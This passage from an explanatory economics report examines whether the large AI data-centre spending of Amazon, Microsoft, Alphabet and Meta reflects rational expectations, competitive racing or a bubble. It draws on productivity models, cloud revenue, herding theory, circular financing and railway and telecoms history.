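They set α at one third. Because α is below one, each additional dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Companies stop investing when another dollar of capital adds just enough output each year to cover the required return r and the rate δ at which capital loses its value:

α · (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ.

With a required return of 15 percent and depreciation of 25 percent, the last dollar has to bring in 40 cents a year. Solving for K gives the best amount of capital:

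K* = z · (α/(r + δ))^(1/(1−α)).

Only productivity, z, changes during the boom, so the best capital stock rises in proportion to it. If productivity doubles, the last dollar of the old stock brings in 63 cents instead of 40. The companies then add capital until the last dollar brings in 40 cents again, which happens when the stock has doubled. An outsider can therefore infer the expected rise in productivity from the growth of the capital stock, without knowing what return the companies require.

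The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out or became obsolete that year, which puts the whole stock at $620 billion. Actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. Let G be the factor by which productivity rises, K₀ the old stock and I the four years' investment. For simplicity, the whole expansion happens in the first year, so

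I = K₀ · [δ + (G − 1) + 3δG].

In words, the investment pays for one year's depreciation of the old stock, the expansion to the new stock, and three years' depreciation of the new stock. Solving for G gives

G = (I/K₀ + 1 − δ)/(1 + 3δ) = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.69.

The companies spend $155 billion to cover depreciation on the old stock, $1,047 billion on expansion and $1,250 billion to cover depreciation on the new stock, so about half of the money only keeps the larger stock from shrinking. They end up with about $1,667 billion of capital. To break even, it has to bring in 40 percent of its value each year after running costs, or about $667 billion. That is 2.7 times the $248 billion a year that the same calculation gives for the stock they had in 2022.

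The calculation assumes that the bet is rational, so it is not evidence for that. It shows how large a rise in productivity a defender of the spending has to expect. Anyone who expects a much smaller rise must conclude that the companies are overspending or have another reason to spend.

### How much the factor depends on the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The first two results are Wachter and Wachter's own, and the others come from applying their model to different inputs.

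| Assumption | Implied productivity factor |
|---|---|
| As published | 2.7 |
| Capital loses 15 percent of its value a year instead of 25 | 2.2 |
| Spending in 2027 is the same as in 2026 | 2.4 |
| Half of the 2022 spending had nothing to do with AI | 4.4 |
| Capital builds up year by year as the companies spend | 3.5 |
| Racing accounts for a quarter of the 2024–2027 spending | 2.1 |
| Racing accounts for half of it | 1.6 |

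The lower depreciation rate assumes that a third of a data centre's cost goes to buildings and power equipment that last twenty years, and the rest to computing equipment that lasts five. The 2027 figure matters because it makes up 44 percent of the four-year total and is only an estimate. Other corrections raise the factor. Amazon's 2022 spending, for instance, included warehouses, so the AI sector probably started smaller than $620 billion and has grown by more. The spending also came late in the period, so the new equipment has less time to lose value before the end of 2027.

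If companies are racing, the factor they expect is lower than the one inferred from their spending, and even a weak racing motive makes a difference. Suppose each dollar of new capital also protects five cents a year of profit that the company would otherwise lose to a rival. The last dollar then needs to bring in only 35 cents of new income instead of 40, so the best capital stock is 22 percent larger at the same productivity. An observer who didn't know about the protected profit would attribute the extra capital to better technology and infer a factor of 2.7, when the companies expected 2.2. If each dollar protected ten cents, the true expectation would be 1.7.

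Wachter and Wachter cite a 1980 result by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz that companies in a winner-take-all research race invest more than would be best for them jointly. They write that the current buildout fits this pattern. If the market shares the companies expect add up to more than the whole market, their total investment reflects a larger gain than any consistent set of beliefs would support.

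They respond by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The factors are 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. So each company's budget implies a large expected gain even on its own. But this doesn't rule out racing as a motive, because the calculation treats capex meant to keep existing customers the same as capex meant to bring in new income.

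The paper also gives reasons why the companies might invest too little. Cautious managers may avoid difficult or risky investments, and a company with market power may limit investment to keep prices high. In either case, the expected gain would be larger than 2.7. Budgets can show only what managers believe about AI, and those beliefs may be wrong.

### What the model projects for 2030

The AI sector in the model produced only about 3 percent of output before the boom, so multiplying its productivity by 2.7 adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50 percent probability.

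| Further jumps | Probability | Added GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | Yearly AI investment after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40 percent for the highest case, but the abstract and the detailed results give 58.)

Only the 5 percent figure follows from the companies' budgets. The higher figures depend on the 50 percent probabilities, which Wachter and Wachter chose to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. Even the lowest figure is far above some economists' estimates. Daron Acemoglu, who bases his estimate on the tasks AI can do, expects AI to raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

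The last column implies that if the companies are right about the first jump and no other follows, their yearly investment will settle at $441 billion, 60 percent below the estimate for 2027. A steep fall in spending would therefore not prove that the earlier spending was a mistake, since spending would also fall if the companies had finished expanding and were only replacing old equipment.

Wachter and Wachter compare the AI spending boom with the building of the American railways. The network grew from about 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and the country later abandoned roughly 63 percent of it. GDP per person still nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910. The comparison supports the view that a useful technology can survive considerable overbuilding. It is a weaker defence of the investors, because a railway could make farmers and shippers richer without repaying the people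 who financed it.

### An optimum for the whole economy

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built a model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) that estimates what AI could produce and how much investment that would justify. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with the model's default settings, the best level of investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and some 65 times what the five companies spent on capex that year.

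The technical paper *GATE* (2025) models a loop in which spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing, which lets AI do a larger share of the work that people now do for pay. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. In the model, expanding the stock of chips costs more the faster it happens. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls all investment, chooses the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time.

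The $25 trillion is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year. AI that could do all their work would produce roughly that much each year, and more as the number of chips grew. As a crude illustration, reaching that point six months earlier would be worth about $25 trillion. A data centre costing tens of billions of dollars looks cheap by comparison if it speeds up automation even slightly.

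Potlogea and Ho tried two corrections. The first accounts for companies not capturing all the benefits of their research, because others copy it. Even when the planner counts each dollar of research as only ten cents, the optimal investment for 2025 barely changes, probably because the correction applies to research and not to buying chips. The second accounts for uncertainty by having the planner assume an even chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks. With both corrections, the optimum falls from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still about 40 times the five companies' capex in 2025.

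The world may be investing far too little, or something may be wrong with the model. Potlogea and Ho take both possibilities seriously and say they cannot pin down the reason for the gap. Investors may see important flaws in the model, expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will soon be cheap enough for physical work. GATE's makers consider its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They still think the results are some evidence that current investment is too low, to be weighed against the harm AI development might do.

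A larger obstacle to using GATE in the dispute about capex is that the best investment for the whole economy is different from the best investment for Amazon. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and creates $300 million of value, but competition and low prices leave $220 million of that with customers. GATE's planner would build it, but a company would not, because it would receive only the remaining $80 million.

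A data centre can also be worth building for its owner but not for the economy as a whole. If it costs $100 million, creates $90 million of new value that all goes to its owner, and takes another $30 million of profit from a competitor, the owner comes out $20 million ahead. The company therefore builds it, although the economy loses $10 million. GATE leaves out market structure and strategic behaviour, as the technical paper acknowledges, so it cannot be used to estimate how often either case occurs.

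The GATE model shows that fast spending alone doesn't prove rivalry. Cahn's imaginary monopolist builds slowly to avoid early design mistakes. GATE's planner has no rivals either, but it invests a quarter of world output at once to avoid years of lost output. A real monopolist would build less quickly than the planner, which also counts benefits that no company could collect.

### Orders and shortages

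The companies' more immediate defence is that customers are buying what they build. The table shows their cloud businesses in the third quarter of 2026. Backlog is contracted revenue for services the company has not yet delivered.

| | Revenue, $ billion | Growth in a year | Operating income, $ billion (a year earlier) | Backlog, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39% | 17.8 (11.4) | 578 |
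| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 11.1 (3.6) | 561 |
| Microsoft Azure | – | 48% | – | 627 (March) |

Amazon's growth was its fastest in nearly five years, up from 37 percent in the previous quarter, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Its backlog more than doubled in a year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), which covers the earnings call. *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) gives Google Cloud's operating income, and *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the Azure growth rate. Microsoft's backlog figure, from Wachter and Wachter, is six months older than the others and covers all the company's commercial contracts, so it is not strictly comparable.

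Part of Google's growth came from hardware sales. Google has begun selling complete systems built around the AI chips it designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called these sales "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). A one-off hardware sale is weaker evidence of future use of Google's data centres than a contract to rent computing.

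Cai and Sriram (2026) report in *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* that Alphabet expects to turn more than 55 percent of Google Cloud's backlog into revenue within two years. That is at least $308 billion, or $154 billion a year. Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue was $123 billion at an annual rate, so signed contracts alone would raise annual revenue by about a quarter. However, these figures don't subtract running costs, and a customer in financial trouble may not be able to pay.

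All three companies also say demand exceeds their capacity. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts, according to Chittum. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut did not reflect doubts about demand.

According to Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Pichai said Google was working to add capacity to keep up with cloud demand, and that customers used its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, far more heavily than Gemini 3 despite limited capacity. Alphabet is also renting computing from other cloud providers, although its finance chief expects this to reduce profit margins in the near term. It would have little reason to do so if its own data centres were idle.

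The shortages suggest how the cloud companies would behave if their rivals held back, which is the test of whether they are racing. If Microsoft and Google had to stop building, many of their waiting customers would turn to Amazon, which would then have a reason to build more than it does now. This is the best evidence that much of the cloud companies' spending is not a response to each other.

But a shortage depends on the price. If cloud companies underprice computing to win customers, demand will exceed supply even when each new server loses money. Their operating profits make such losses less likely for the business as a whole, but those figures combine AI with older and perhaps more profitable services.

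The evidence also has little bearing on Meta, which accounts for about a fifth of the four companies' planned spending and has no comparable cloud business. Meta's case depends on its own products. Its AI model, Muse, currently takes a lot of computing to run. According to Fitzgerald, Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to earn a profit once its sources of revenue have grown. This forecast may prove right, but it is weaker evidence than customer orders would be.

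### Jassy's defence

On Amazon's earnings call at the end of October, Jassy gave the fullest defence of the spending. He said Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that "customers are gobbling it up", as D'Innocenzio reports. He expects Amazon Web Services to grow by over 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue in five to ten years.

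Revenue is now running at $184 billion a year. Two years of 40 percent growth would take it to about $361 billion. To reach $1 trillion in five years, the short end of Jassy's range, it would have to keep growing by 40 percent a year. Reaching it in ten years, the long end, would require only about 18 percent. A shareholder who accepts his forecast for 2028 could therefore still doubt that revenue will reach $1 trillion in five years.

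When an analyst asked about the capital spending this growth would require, Jassy called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity." He said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the world did not work that way. According to Fitzgerald, he also said Amazon could fund the plan. Amazon's free cash flow is negative, so it can do this only by drawing on its savings or raising outside money.

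Jassy's answer does not explain why Amazon could not take longer. Customers may want the computing now and not in 2040, in which case Amazon would hurry even if it had no competitors. Or they may go to another company if Amazon is slow. According to 鲍, Jassy also said that Amazon had to invest to keep its leading position, which suggests that rivals were at least part of the reason.

It is unclear whether shareholders thought the spending was a good bet. Amazon's shares fell by about 7 percent after it reported its results, and Alphabet's fell by almost 13 percent the day after it reported. Microsoft's rose by about 4 percent in extended trading. If shareholders thought that more capex was destroying value, their reaction would count against the assumption that the companies maximise value. But Amazon had also missed forecasts for revenue and profit, and Google's search business had slowed,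 so the falls cannot be attributed to capex alone.

### Why not wait?

In the earlier example of a $100 million data centre, waiting a year to learn about demand was worth $27.3 million, against $10 million for building at once. Suppose that if demand is strong, the delay permanently costs the company $38 million of the $60 million gain, because customers drop projects they cannot run. Waiting then gains $22 million half the time, which is worth $10 million today, so the company does no better by waiting than by building at once, even though it has no rival.

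The time it takes to build a data centre makes delay more expensive. If construction takes two years, a data centre started at the end of 2026 will open at the end of 2028. A company that waits until then to see whether demand has lasted cannot serve that demand before the end of 2030. The companies' contracts show how far ahead they have to plan. In January 2026 Alphabet signed a $9.9 billion agreement for electricity from 2027 to 2047, and some of the data-centre leases it had signed by March will not begin until 2031, according to Wachter and Wachter. Meta attributed part of an increase in its 2026 spending forecast to data centres it will need in later years.

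Long construction times also make mistakes more expensive, since a company has to commit before it knows what demand will be. Buildings and power take longer to put in place than servers, so a cautious company could put up the building, connect it to the grid and buy the servers only when customers arrive. But most of Alphabet's technical spending goes on servers and networking equipment. These lose value quickly whether or not anyone uses them, so Alphabet presumably expects them to be in use soon.

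A company that waits to build can lose customers to rivals. If Amazon turns away a customer who then signs a five-year contract with Google, Amazon has a reason to race. But if the customer can't find computing capacity anywhere, no rival gains the sale, and Amazon would have the same reason to build even without competitors. The shortages at all three cloud companies suggest that this second case is common now, though it will become less common as new data centres open.

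### Customers with the sellers' money

One objection is that some of the demand comes from AI developers that the cloud companies finance. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic, in turn, has agreed to secure up to five gigawatts of computing on Amazon's Trainium chips. (The industry measures large data centres by the electrical power they use.) OpenAI has committed to about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027.

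At the $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter use, building enough capacity to serve both commitments in full would cost $70 billion to $105 billion. The upper figure is nearly half of Amazon's capex for 2026. When a bank pays to rent servers from its ordinary revenue, its order is independent evidence that computing is worth the price. A developer's order is weaker evidence if the developer pays with money its supplier invested in it, though it may well have paying users of its own.

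Even orders that developers pay for with their own money may come from a race between them. If so, a limit on Microsoft's and Google's data centres might lead Amazon to build more, while a limit on how much computing developers could use would reduce the orders Amazon receives.

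## The case that the spending is a bubble

Those who see a bubble think the companies expect too much from AI or can raise money too easily. They can hold this view and still think AI is useful, because customers may want a great deal of computing but less than the companies are building, or may pay less for it than the companies assume.

### A bubble in parts of the market

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, propose a way to test for an AI bubble and give a verdict as of May 2026. They start from the prices of shares and other assets. An asset's price P is the sum of F, the discounted income its owner can reasonably expect, and B, whatever buyers pay on top of that:

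P = F + B.

A bubble can last for years even among investors who calculate correctly, as long as they expect to sell at a higher price. This kind of bubble collapses if it stops growing. Suppose a share worth $100 trades at $120, and investors require a return of 10 percent. They will pay the extra $20 only if they expect that premium to grow to $22 in a year. If they see a one in ten chance that the premium vanishes, it has to reach about $24.40 when it survives.

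Nobody can observe a company's fundamental value, so Wang and Chen propose combining five kinds of evidence: how much the company depends on AI, what its expected income is worth, how its share price moves, how much hype surrounds it, and whether its capital spending can pay for itself. They suggest a statistical test of whether the share price grows explosively. But a price can also grow this way because the company's income does, so the test cannot establish a bubble by itself.

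Wang and Chen base their verdict, "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", on other people's evidence and run none of these tests themselves. They are most suspicious of the prices of privately held model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects. They think the largest infrastructure companies are much better supported, because their revenue is real. But model developers and application companies rent computing from the cloud companies, and they would have less to spend at Amazon or Microsoft if investors stopped overpaying for their shares. So some of the cloud companies' real revenue may depend on a bubble among their customers.

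Wang and Chen also describe the cloud companies' capex as partly defensive, since a company that does not invest may lose customers. They add that defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return. In the earlier example of the servers that bring in $38 million a year, the managers were right to build, but the shareholders are still $5.5 million poorer than before the rival appeared. Low returns alone therefore do not show that there is a bubble, because a race can produce them even when nobody makes a mistake.

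### Managers who follow each other

Herding can spread a mistake through an industry. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This can help their careers even though it wastes money. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, set out the model step by step and showed that herding needs weaker assumptions than Scharfstein and Stein had thought.

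Suppose half of all managers are smart. A smart manager's private forecast of demand is right 80 percent of the time, while the others' forecasts are no better than a coin toss. No manager knows which kind he is. Everyone initially believes there is a 55 percent chance that demand for a new data centre will be strong. The data centre will gain $100 million if demand is strong and lose $150 million if it is weak.

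The manager of company A gets a favourable forecast, which raises his estimate of the chance of strong demand to 69 percent. At those odds, building has an expected gain of about $24 million, so he builds. The manager of company B then gets an unfavourable forecast. He can tell from A's decision that A's forecast was favourable, and the two forecasts cancel out, which leaves his estimate of the chance of strong demand at 55 percent. At those odds, a data centre would lose $12.5 million on average, so B's shareholders would want him not to build.

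But future employers will judge him by whether his decision matched demand. If they take his decision as his honest opinion, they will put the chance that he is smart at 62 percent if he was right and 29 percent if he was wrong. Strong demand is still slightly more likely than weak demand, so building is better for his reputation. He would also have built after a favourable forecast, so nobody can learn anything about demand from his decision.

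Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required smart managers to make similar errors, so that a manager who failed alongside others might look unlucky instead of foolish. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that this condition is necessary only in a special case, which in the example would require strong and weak demand to be exactly equally likely at the start. They also discuss herding among investors who care only about profit. These investors may reasonably copy earlier ones, because several earlier decisions are better evidence than one private forecast. If the early investors were unlucky, everyone who copies them repeats their mistake.

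Herding complicates the test for racing because a herding manager's spending, like a racer's, depends on his rival's. If A were bound not to build, B would have only his own unfavourable forecast to go on and would not build either. But holding back would benefit B's company and hurt only his career, whereas a racing company that held back would lose customers.

How much herding is happening at the hyperscalers is hard to tell. Pichai's remark that underinvesting is the greater risk is consistent with a manager following the herd, but also with one who fears losing customers. The theory fits Zuckerberg less well, because he controls Meta's shareholder votes and has little need to impress another employer.

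### Optimism about demand

Companies can also overbuild without copying each other. If customers will need 100 units of computing and four companies each expect to supply 40, they will build 160 units in total, even though all four forecast total demand correctly. John Mihaljevic, an investor who compares AI capex with the telecoms boom in an undated essay, thinks this happened in the 1990s, when each telecoms company expected its network to be superior and win most of the traffic.

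Shortages can make demand look larger than it is. Wang and Chen warn that chip buyers may place double orders while supplies are short, which produces revenue that disappears once supplies recover. Cloud demand could be overstated in a similar way if a customer who needs one cluster of servers asks Amazon, Microsoft and Google for it, and all three count the request as unmet demand. Signed contracts are less prone to this problem because a customer cannot simply drop them when another supplier has room.

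High hopes may also be reasonable when investors form them. Wang and Chen cite a model by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi in which the prices of innovative companies rise and then fall as investors learn how productive a new technology is. This looks like a bubble in hindsight, even though the investors ignored no evidence. Wang and Chen also cite research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, which found that after an industry's shares rose sharply, a crash was more likely but average returns were not necessarily lower.

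### A supplier that finances its customer

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) traces such a deal between Amazon and Anthropic. Grogan is a harsh critic of the developers' finances, and his interpretation of the deal is more open to dispute than the sequence of payments.

Amazon committed $4 billion to Anthropic in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024, when Amazon Web Services became Anthropic's main cloud and training partner. Anthropic pays Amazon for cloud services and the use of its Trainium chips. Investors valued Anthropic at $18.5 billion in February 2024, $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026. By then Amazon's stake had a reported value of $60.6 billion, more than seven times what Amazon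 had paid. The stake has no public market, so Amazon estimates its value with its own models.

If Anthropic spent the whole $8 billion at Amazon Web Services, Amazon would report $8 billion of revenue and, at the cloud business's recent operating margin of about 39 percent, $3.1 billion of operating profit. The real cost of Amazon's stake would be the roughly $4.9 billion it spent on serving Anthropic. Amazon might also use the $8 billion of sales to justify buying more servers.

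Grogan argues this arrangement removes a normal restraint on spending. An ordinary investor would press Anthropic to use less computing, but an investor that also sells Anthropic computing gains when it uses more. He also thinks later investors start from the previous round's valuation, so each valuation supports the next.

The $8 billion is still too small to explain the growth of Amazon's cloud business, whose quarterly revenue rose by about $13 billion in the past year. Anthropic also raised $13 billion in the September 2025 round and $30 billion in the February 2026 round, and it has paying customers. Amazon had a competitive reason to invest, too, because Google has also invested in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud computing.

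The arrangement does make Amazon more vulnerable to a change in investor sentiment. If investors stopped financing Anthropic and its own revenue could not fill the gap, Anthropic would have to order less computing. Amazon's cloud revenue and the value of its Anthropic stake would then fall together, just as the new servers arrived. Grogan wrote in March 2026 that the circular structure was already collapsing. That looks wrong so far, since Amazon's cloud business is growing at its fastest rate in nearly five years.

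### Railways and telecoms

Overbuilding has followed useful inventions before. During Britain's Railway Mania, companies needed Parliament's permission for each new line. Parliament approved 91 miles of railway in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, according to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010). Investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, not far below the national government's budget of about £50 million. The other railway figures in the table come from *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015).

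The American telecoms boom followed a 1996 law that opened the industry to competition. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks cost roughly $100 billion. The 1.5 percent of GDP figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate for the whole boom. The remaining telecoms figures come from Mihaljevic, who gives few sources for them, so they are less reliable than the railway figures.

| | British railways, 1840s | US telecoms, late 1990s |
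|---|---|---|
| Investment | About £44 million in 1847; construction equal to 6.7% of GDP | About $100 billion on long-distance fibre; telecoms boom about 1.5% of GDP at its peak |
| Demand forecast | Heavy traffic between large cities | Internet traffic doubling every 100 days |
| Actual demand | 180% more passengers, on 205% more track | About 85% of the new fibre unused in the mid-2000s |
| Prices | Passenger receipts up only 109% | Price of network capacity down about 90% |
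| Investors | Shares down 66% from their peak by April 1850; dividends down from 7.0% of par value to 2.7% | About $2 trillion of share value lost; two dozen companies bankrupt in 2001 and 2002 |

Odlyzko blames the railway losses mainly on error. He argues that for years investors ignored reliable evidence that traffic would not cover the cost of the new lines. Odlyzko (2016), *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, describes one of the mistaken beliefs. Railways depended mainly on short local journeys, but most people in the 1840s thought they earned their money by connecting large cities, and so wanted straight lines that bypassed the towns on the way.

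Odlyzko's 2016 paper starts from a reconstruction by Mark Casson, who designed a 13,000-mile British rail network that could have done the work of the 20,000 miles in use in 1914, for about a quarter less in construction costs. Casson thought that more government planning in the 1840s would have avoided most of the waste. Odlyzko disagrees because he thinks the planners would have shared the false beliefs about traffic. For example, Robert Peel, the prime minister when the boom began, was enthusiastic about straight lines. If Odlyzko is right, Britain would have built many unprofitable railways even without competition between companies.

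Campbell and Turner put more weight on rivalry. They think each railway had to expand once the others did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In 1843, for example, the London and South Western Railway had the 80-mile route from London to Southampton to itself. By 1850 a passenger could instead take the Great Western to Basingstoke and use the London and South Western only for the last 32 miles, a journey about eight miles longer.

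To test the idea, Campbell and Turner calculated how much competition each established company would have faced in 1850 if it had merged with other companies but built no new lines. The companies that would have faced the most competition had expanded the most. Companies with larger networks also earned higher returns in 1850, although profit figures were available for only 17 companies. Campbell and Turner conclude that the managers responded as well as they could, even though their shareholders lost money.

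McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, rejects this defence. He argues that the established railways began the expansion themselves in 1843 and 1844, and that their high returns to shareholders depended on rights issues (sales of new shares to existing shareholders). In his view, easy finance hid the weakness of the new lines, and the expansion was a serious management failure. The established companies may still have feared each other, but they were not simply reacting to the many newcomers in 1845.

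None of these historians estimates how much of the overbuilding came from rivalry and how much from error. Campbell and Turner's comparison helps explain why some companies built more than others, but not why so many rivals had the money to build. A new company could threaten an established one only because investors were willing to pay for lines that would earn very little. Mistaken investors financed much of the rivalry, so error probably caused more of the overbuilding than rivalry did.

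Error probably played an even larger part in the telecoms boom. At the forecast rate of doubling every 100 days, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold in three years. If it doubled only once a year, it would grow eightfold, and a network built for the forecast would be some 250 times too large. Even a monopolist who believed the forecast would have built far too much. Rivalry then led several companies to build competing networks. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables between continents, had a market value of $47 billion in 1999. It lost $3.4 billion in the last quarter of 2001 on revenue of $793 million and filed for bankruptcy early the next year.

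The amount of unused fibre overstates the waste, since extra strands cost little once a company has dug the trench. The fibre also remained useful, and companies such as Netflix later sent video over cheap capacity that earlier investors had paid for. A hyperscaler with surplus servers cannot wait that long for demand, because the servers will be obsolete in about six years.

A crash doesn't prove there was a bubble either. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes a British railway boom in the 1830s that was wildly speculative but still made money for its investors. Share prices collapsed, but a few years later the railways were doing well and people decided the boom had ended too soon. Odlyzko thinks this success encouraged the much larger mistake of the 1840s.

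### How a bubble differs from a race

Suppose two companies are each about to spend $100 million on servers. Company A correctly expects $38 million a year from them and is building only because a rival threatens $20 million of its existing business. Company B has no rival. It expects $45 million a year but will get only $30 million. A binding limit on the rival would stop only Company A, while Company B would stop if it had an accurate forecast, which Company A already has.

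A bubble can end without any agreement between rivals, as soon as investors or managers change their minds or lenders withdraw their money. But a racing company that depends on loans would also have to stop spending if lenders withdrew, so a fall in spending after a credit squeeze would not show whether the spending had been a bubble or part of a race.

Error and rivalry can amplify each other's effect on spending. In the earlier contest for a prize of $160 billion, four companies spent $120 billion between them. If all four mistakenly believed that the prize was worth $240 billion, they would spend $180 billion, more than the prize itself. Correcting the mistake would save $60 billion. An enforced limit of $1 billion each would save $176 billion, even if the companies still believed the mistaken figure. The two savings add up to more than the companies spent because part of the spending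 occurs only when both the mistake and the rivalry are present. For the same reason, it may be impossible to split AI capex into a percentage that is a bubble and a percentage that is a race.

### The reply from revenue

The main reply to the bubble argument is that AI companies have real and fast-growing revenue. Wang and Chen cite Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. But a large part of Nvidia's revenue comes from the hyperscalers' own capital spending, so if the hyperscalers are buying too many chips, Nvidia's sales will stay high until those companies stop buying.

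The growth of cloud revenue is better evidence. Google Cloud's operating income tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and operating income at Amazon's cloud business grew faster than its revenue. The railways' profit per mile, by contrast, fell from £1,811 in 1843 to £1,231 in 1850. Earlier warnings of an AI glut have also been premature. When Mihaljevic wrote his essay, J.P. Morgan Asset Management projected that the five largest companies would spend $249 billion in 2026. Those companies now expect to spend about three times as much, and customers are still waiting for capacity.

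The railway figures are also a reason for caution about current profits. Dividends rose from 4.7 percent of par value in 1843 to 7.0 percent in 1847, the year investment peaked, and fell only as the new lines opened. The cloud companies' 2026 profits likewise come mostly from capacity they installed earlier, when they were spending much less. Those profits are good evidence that the earlier investment met real demand, but it is not yet known what customers will pay for much of the capacity the companies are paying for now.

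## Whether expected revenue covers the spending

Critics of the buildout often say that AI will never earn enough to pay for it. Readers can estimate roughly how much revenue would be enough and compare it with what customers pay now. Current profits can't show whether the claim is true, because they come mostly from older equipment.

### The payback condition

In any given year, AI equipment pays its way if its revenue R is at least

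R = D + O + rK.

D is depreciation, the value the equipment loses during the year, and O is the cost of operating it. K is the part of the purchase price the owner has not yet recovered, and r is the return investors require. Equipment that exactly meets this condition in every year of its life has a net present value of zero.

Suppose the four largest hyperscalers spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their guidance, and all of it goes to AI. (Some of it doesn't, so the results are somewhat too high.) Suppose also that all four split the money as Alphabet split its technical spending in the third quarter, with 65 percent for servers and networking equipment and 35 percent for buildings. That makes $474.5 billion for servers and networking equipment and $255.5 billion for buildings. Finally, suppose the buildings last 20 years.

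If the servers last six years and lose the same value each year, annual depreciation is $79 billion on the servers and $13 billion on the buildings. A required return of 10 percent on $730 billion adds $73 billion. First-year revenue therefore has to exceed operating costs by about $165 billion. If the servers last only three years, that figure rises to about $244 billion.

Annual operating costs are small compared with capital spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. At those rates, $730 billion buys about 19 gigawatts of capacity, which costs about $17 billion a year to run.

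| Life of servers | Depreciation, $ billion | Required return, $ billion | First-year revenue needed, $ billion | With operating costs, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 92 | 73 | 165 | 182 |
| 5 years | 108 | 73 | 181 | 198 |
| 4 years | 131 | 73 | 204 | 222 |
| 3 years | 171 | 73 | 244 | 261 |

Halving the life of the servers would add $79 billion to the requirement, while halving the life of the buildings would add only $13 billion. Raising the required return from 10 to 15 percent would add about $37 billion. So the dispute over returns depends heavily on how long a server stays worth running.

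### How long a server lasts

*Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), a Goldman Sachs study, gives four to six years as the usual estimate of an AI chip's useful life. A chip that age can still work but cost more to run than it earns, because Nvidia releases a much more efficient design every year. In the study's example, a company buys a chip for $50,000 and depreciates it by $10,000 a year over five years. If newer chips make it uneconomic after three years, the company still has $20,000 of its cost on the books.

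The best evidence that AI chips have long useful lives is the rental market. Lee and Greenbaum report that older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, still rent for enough to suggest useful lives of five to six years or more. A company can use its newest chips for training and move older ones to less demanding work, such as some kinds of inference. But Lee and Greenbaum add that rents may be high only because chips are currently scarce. If so, rents will fall when the data centres now under construction open, probably most sharply for older chips.

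The buildings carry a similar risk. According to Lee and Greenbaum, developers are finding that some data centres designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling that the next generation of chips needs. A 20-year life for a building is therefore also an assumption, though an error there would cost less.

A company's choice of accounting life doesn't change how long its servers last. If Alphabet depreciated its servers over five years instead of six, it would report lower profits now but have the same amount of cash. Investors who look only at profits could therefore miss a problem for several years.

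### Sequoia's question

David Cahn, the Sequoia investor who imagined the patient monopolist, also made the best-known estimates of the revenue AI needs. In *AI's $200B Question*, published in September 2023, he warned that companies were building too much capacity, though he thought this would be good in the long term. His estimate had tripled by June 2024, when he wrote *AI's $600B Question*.

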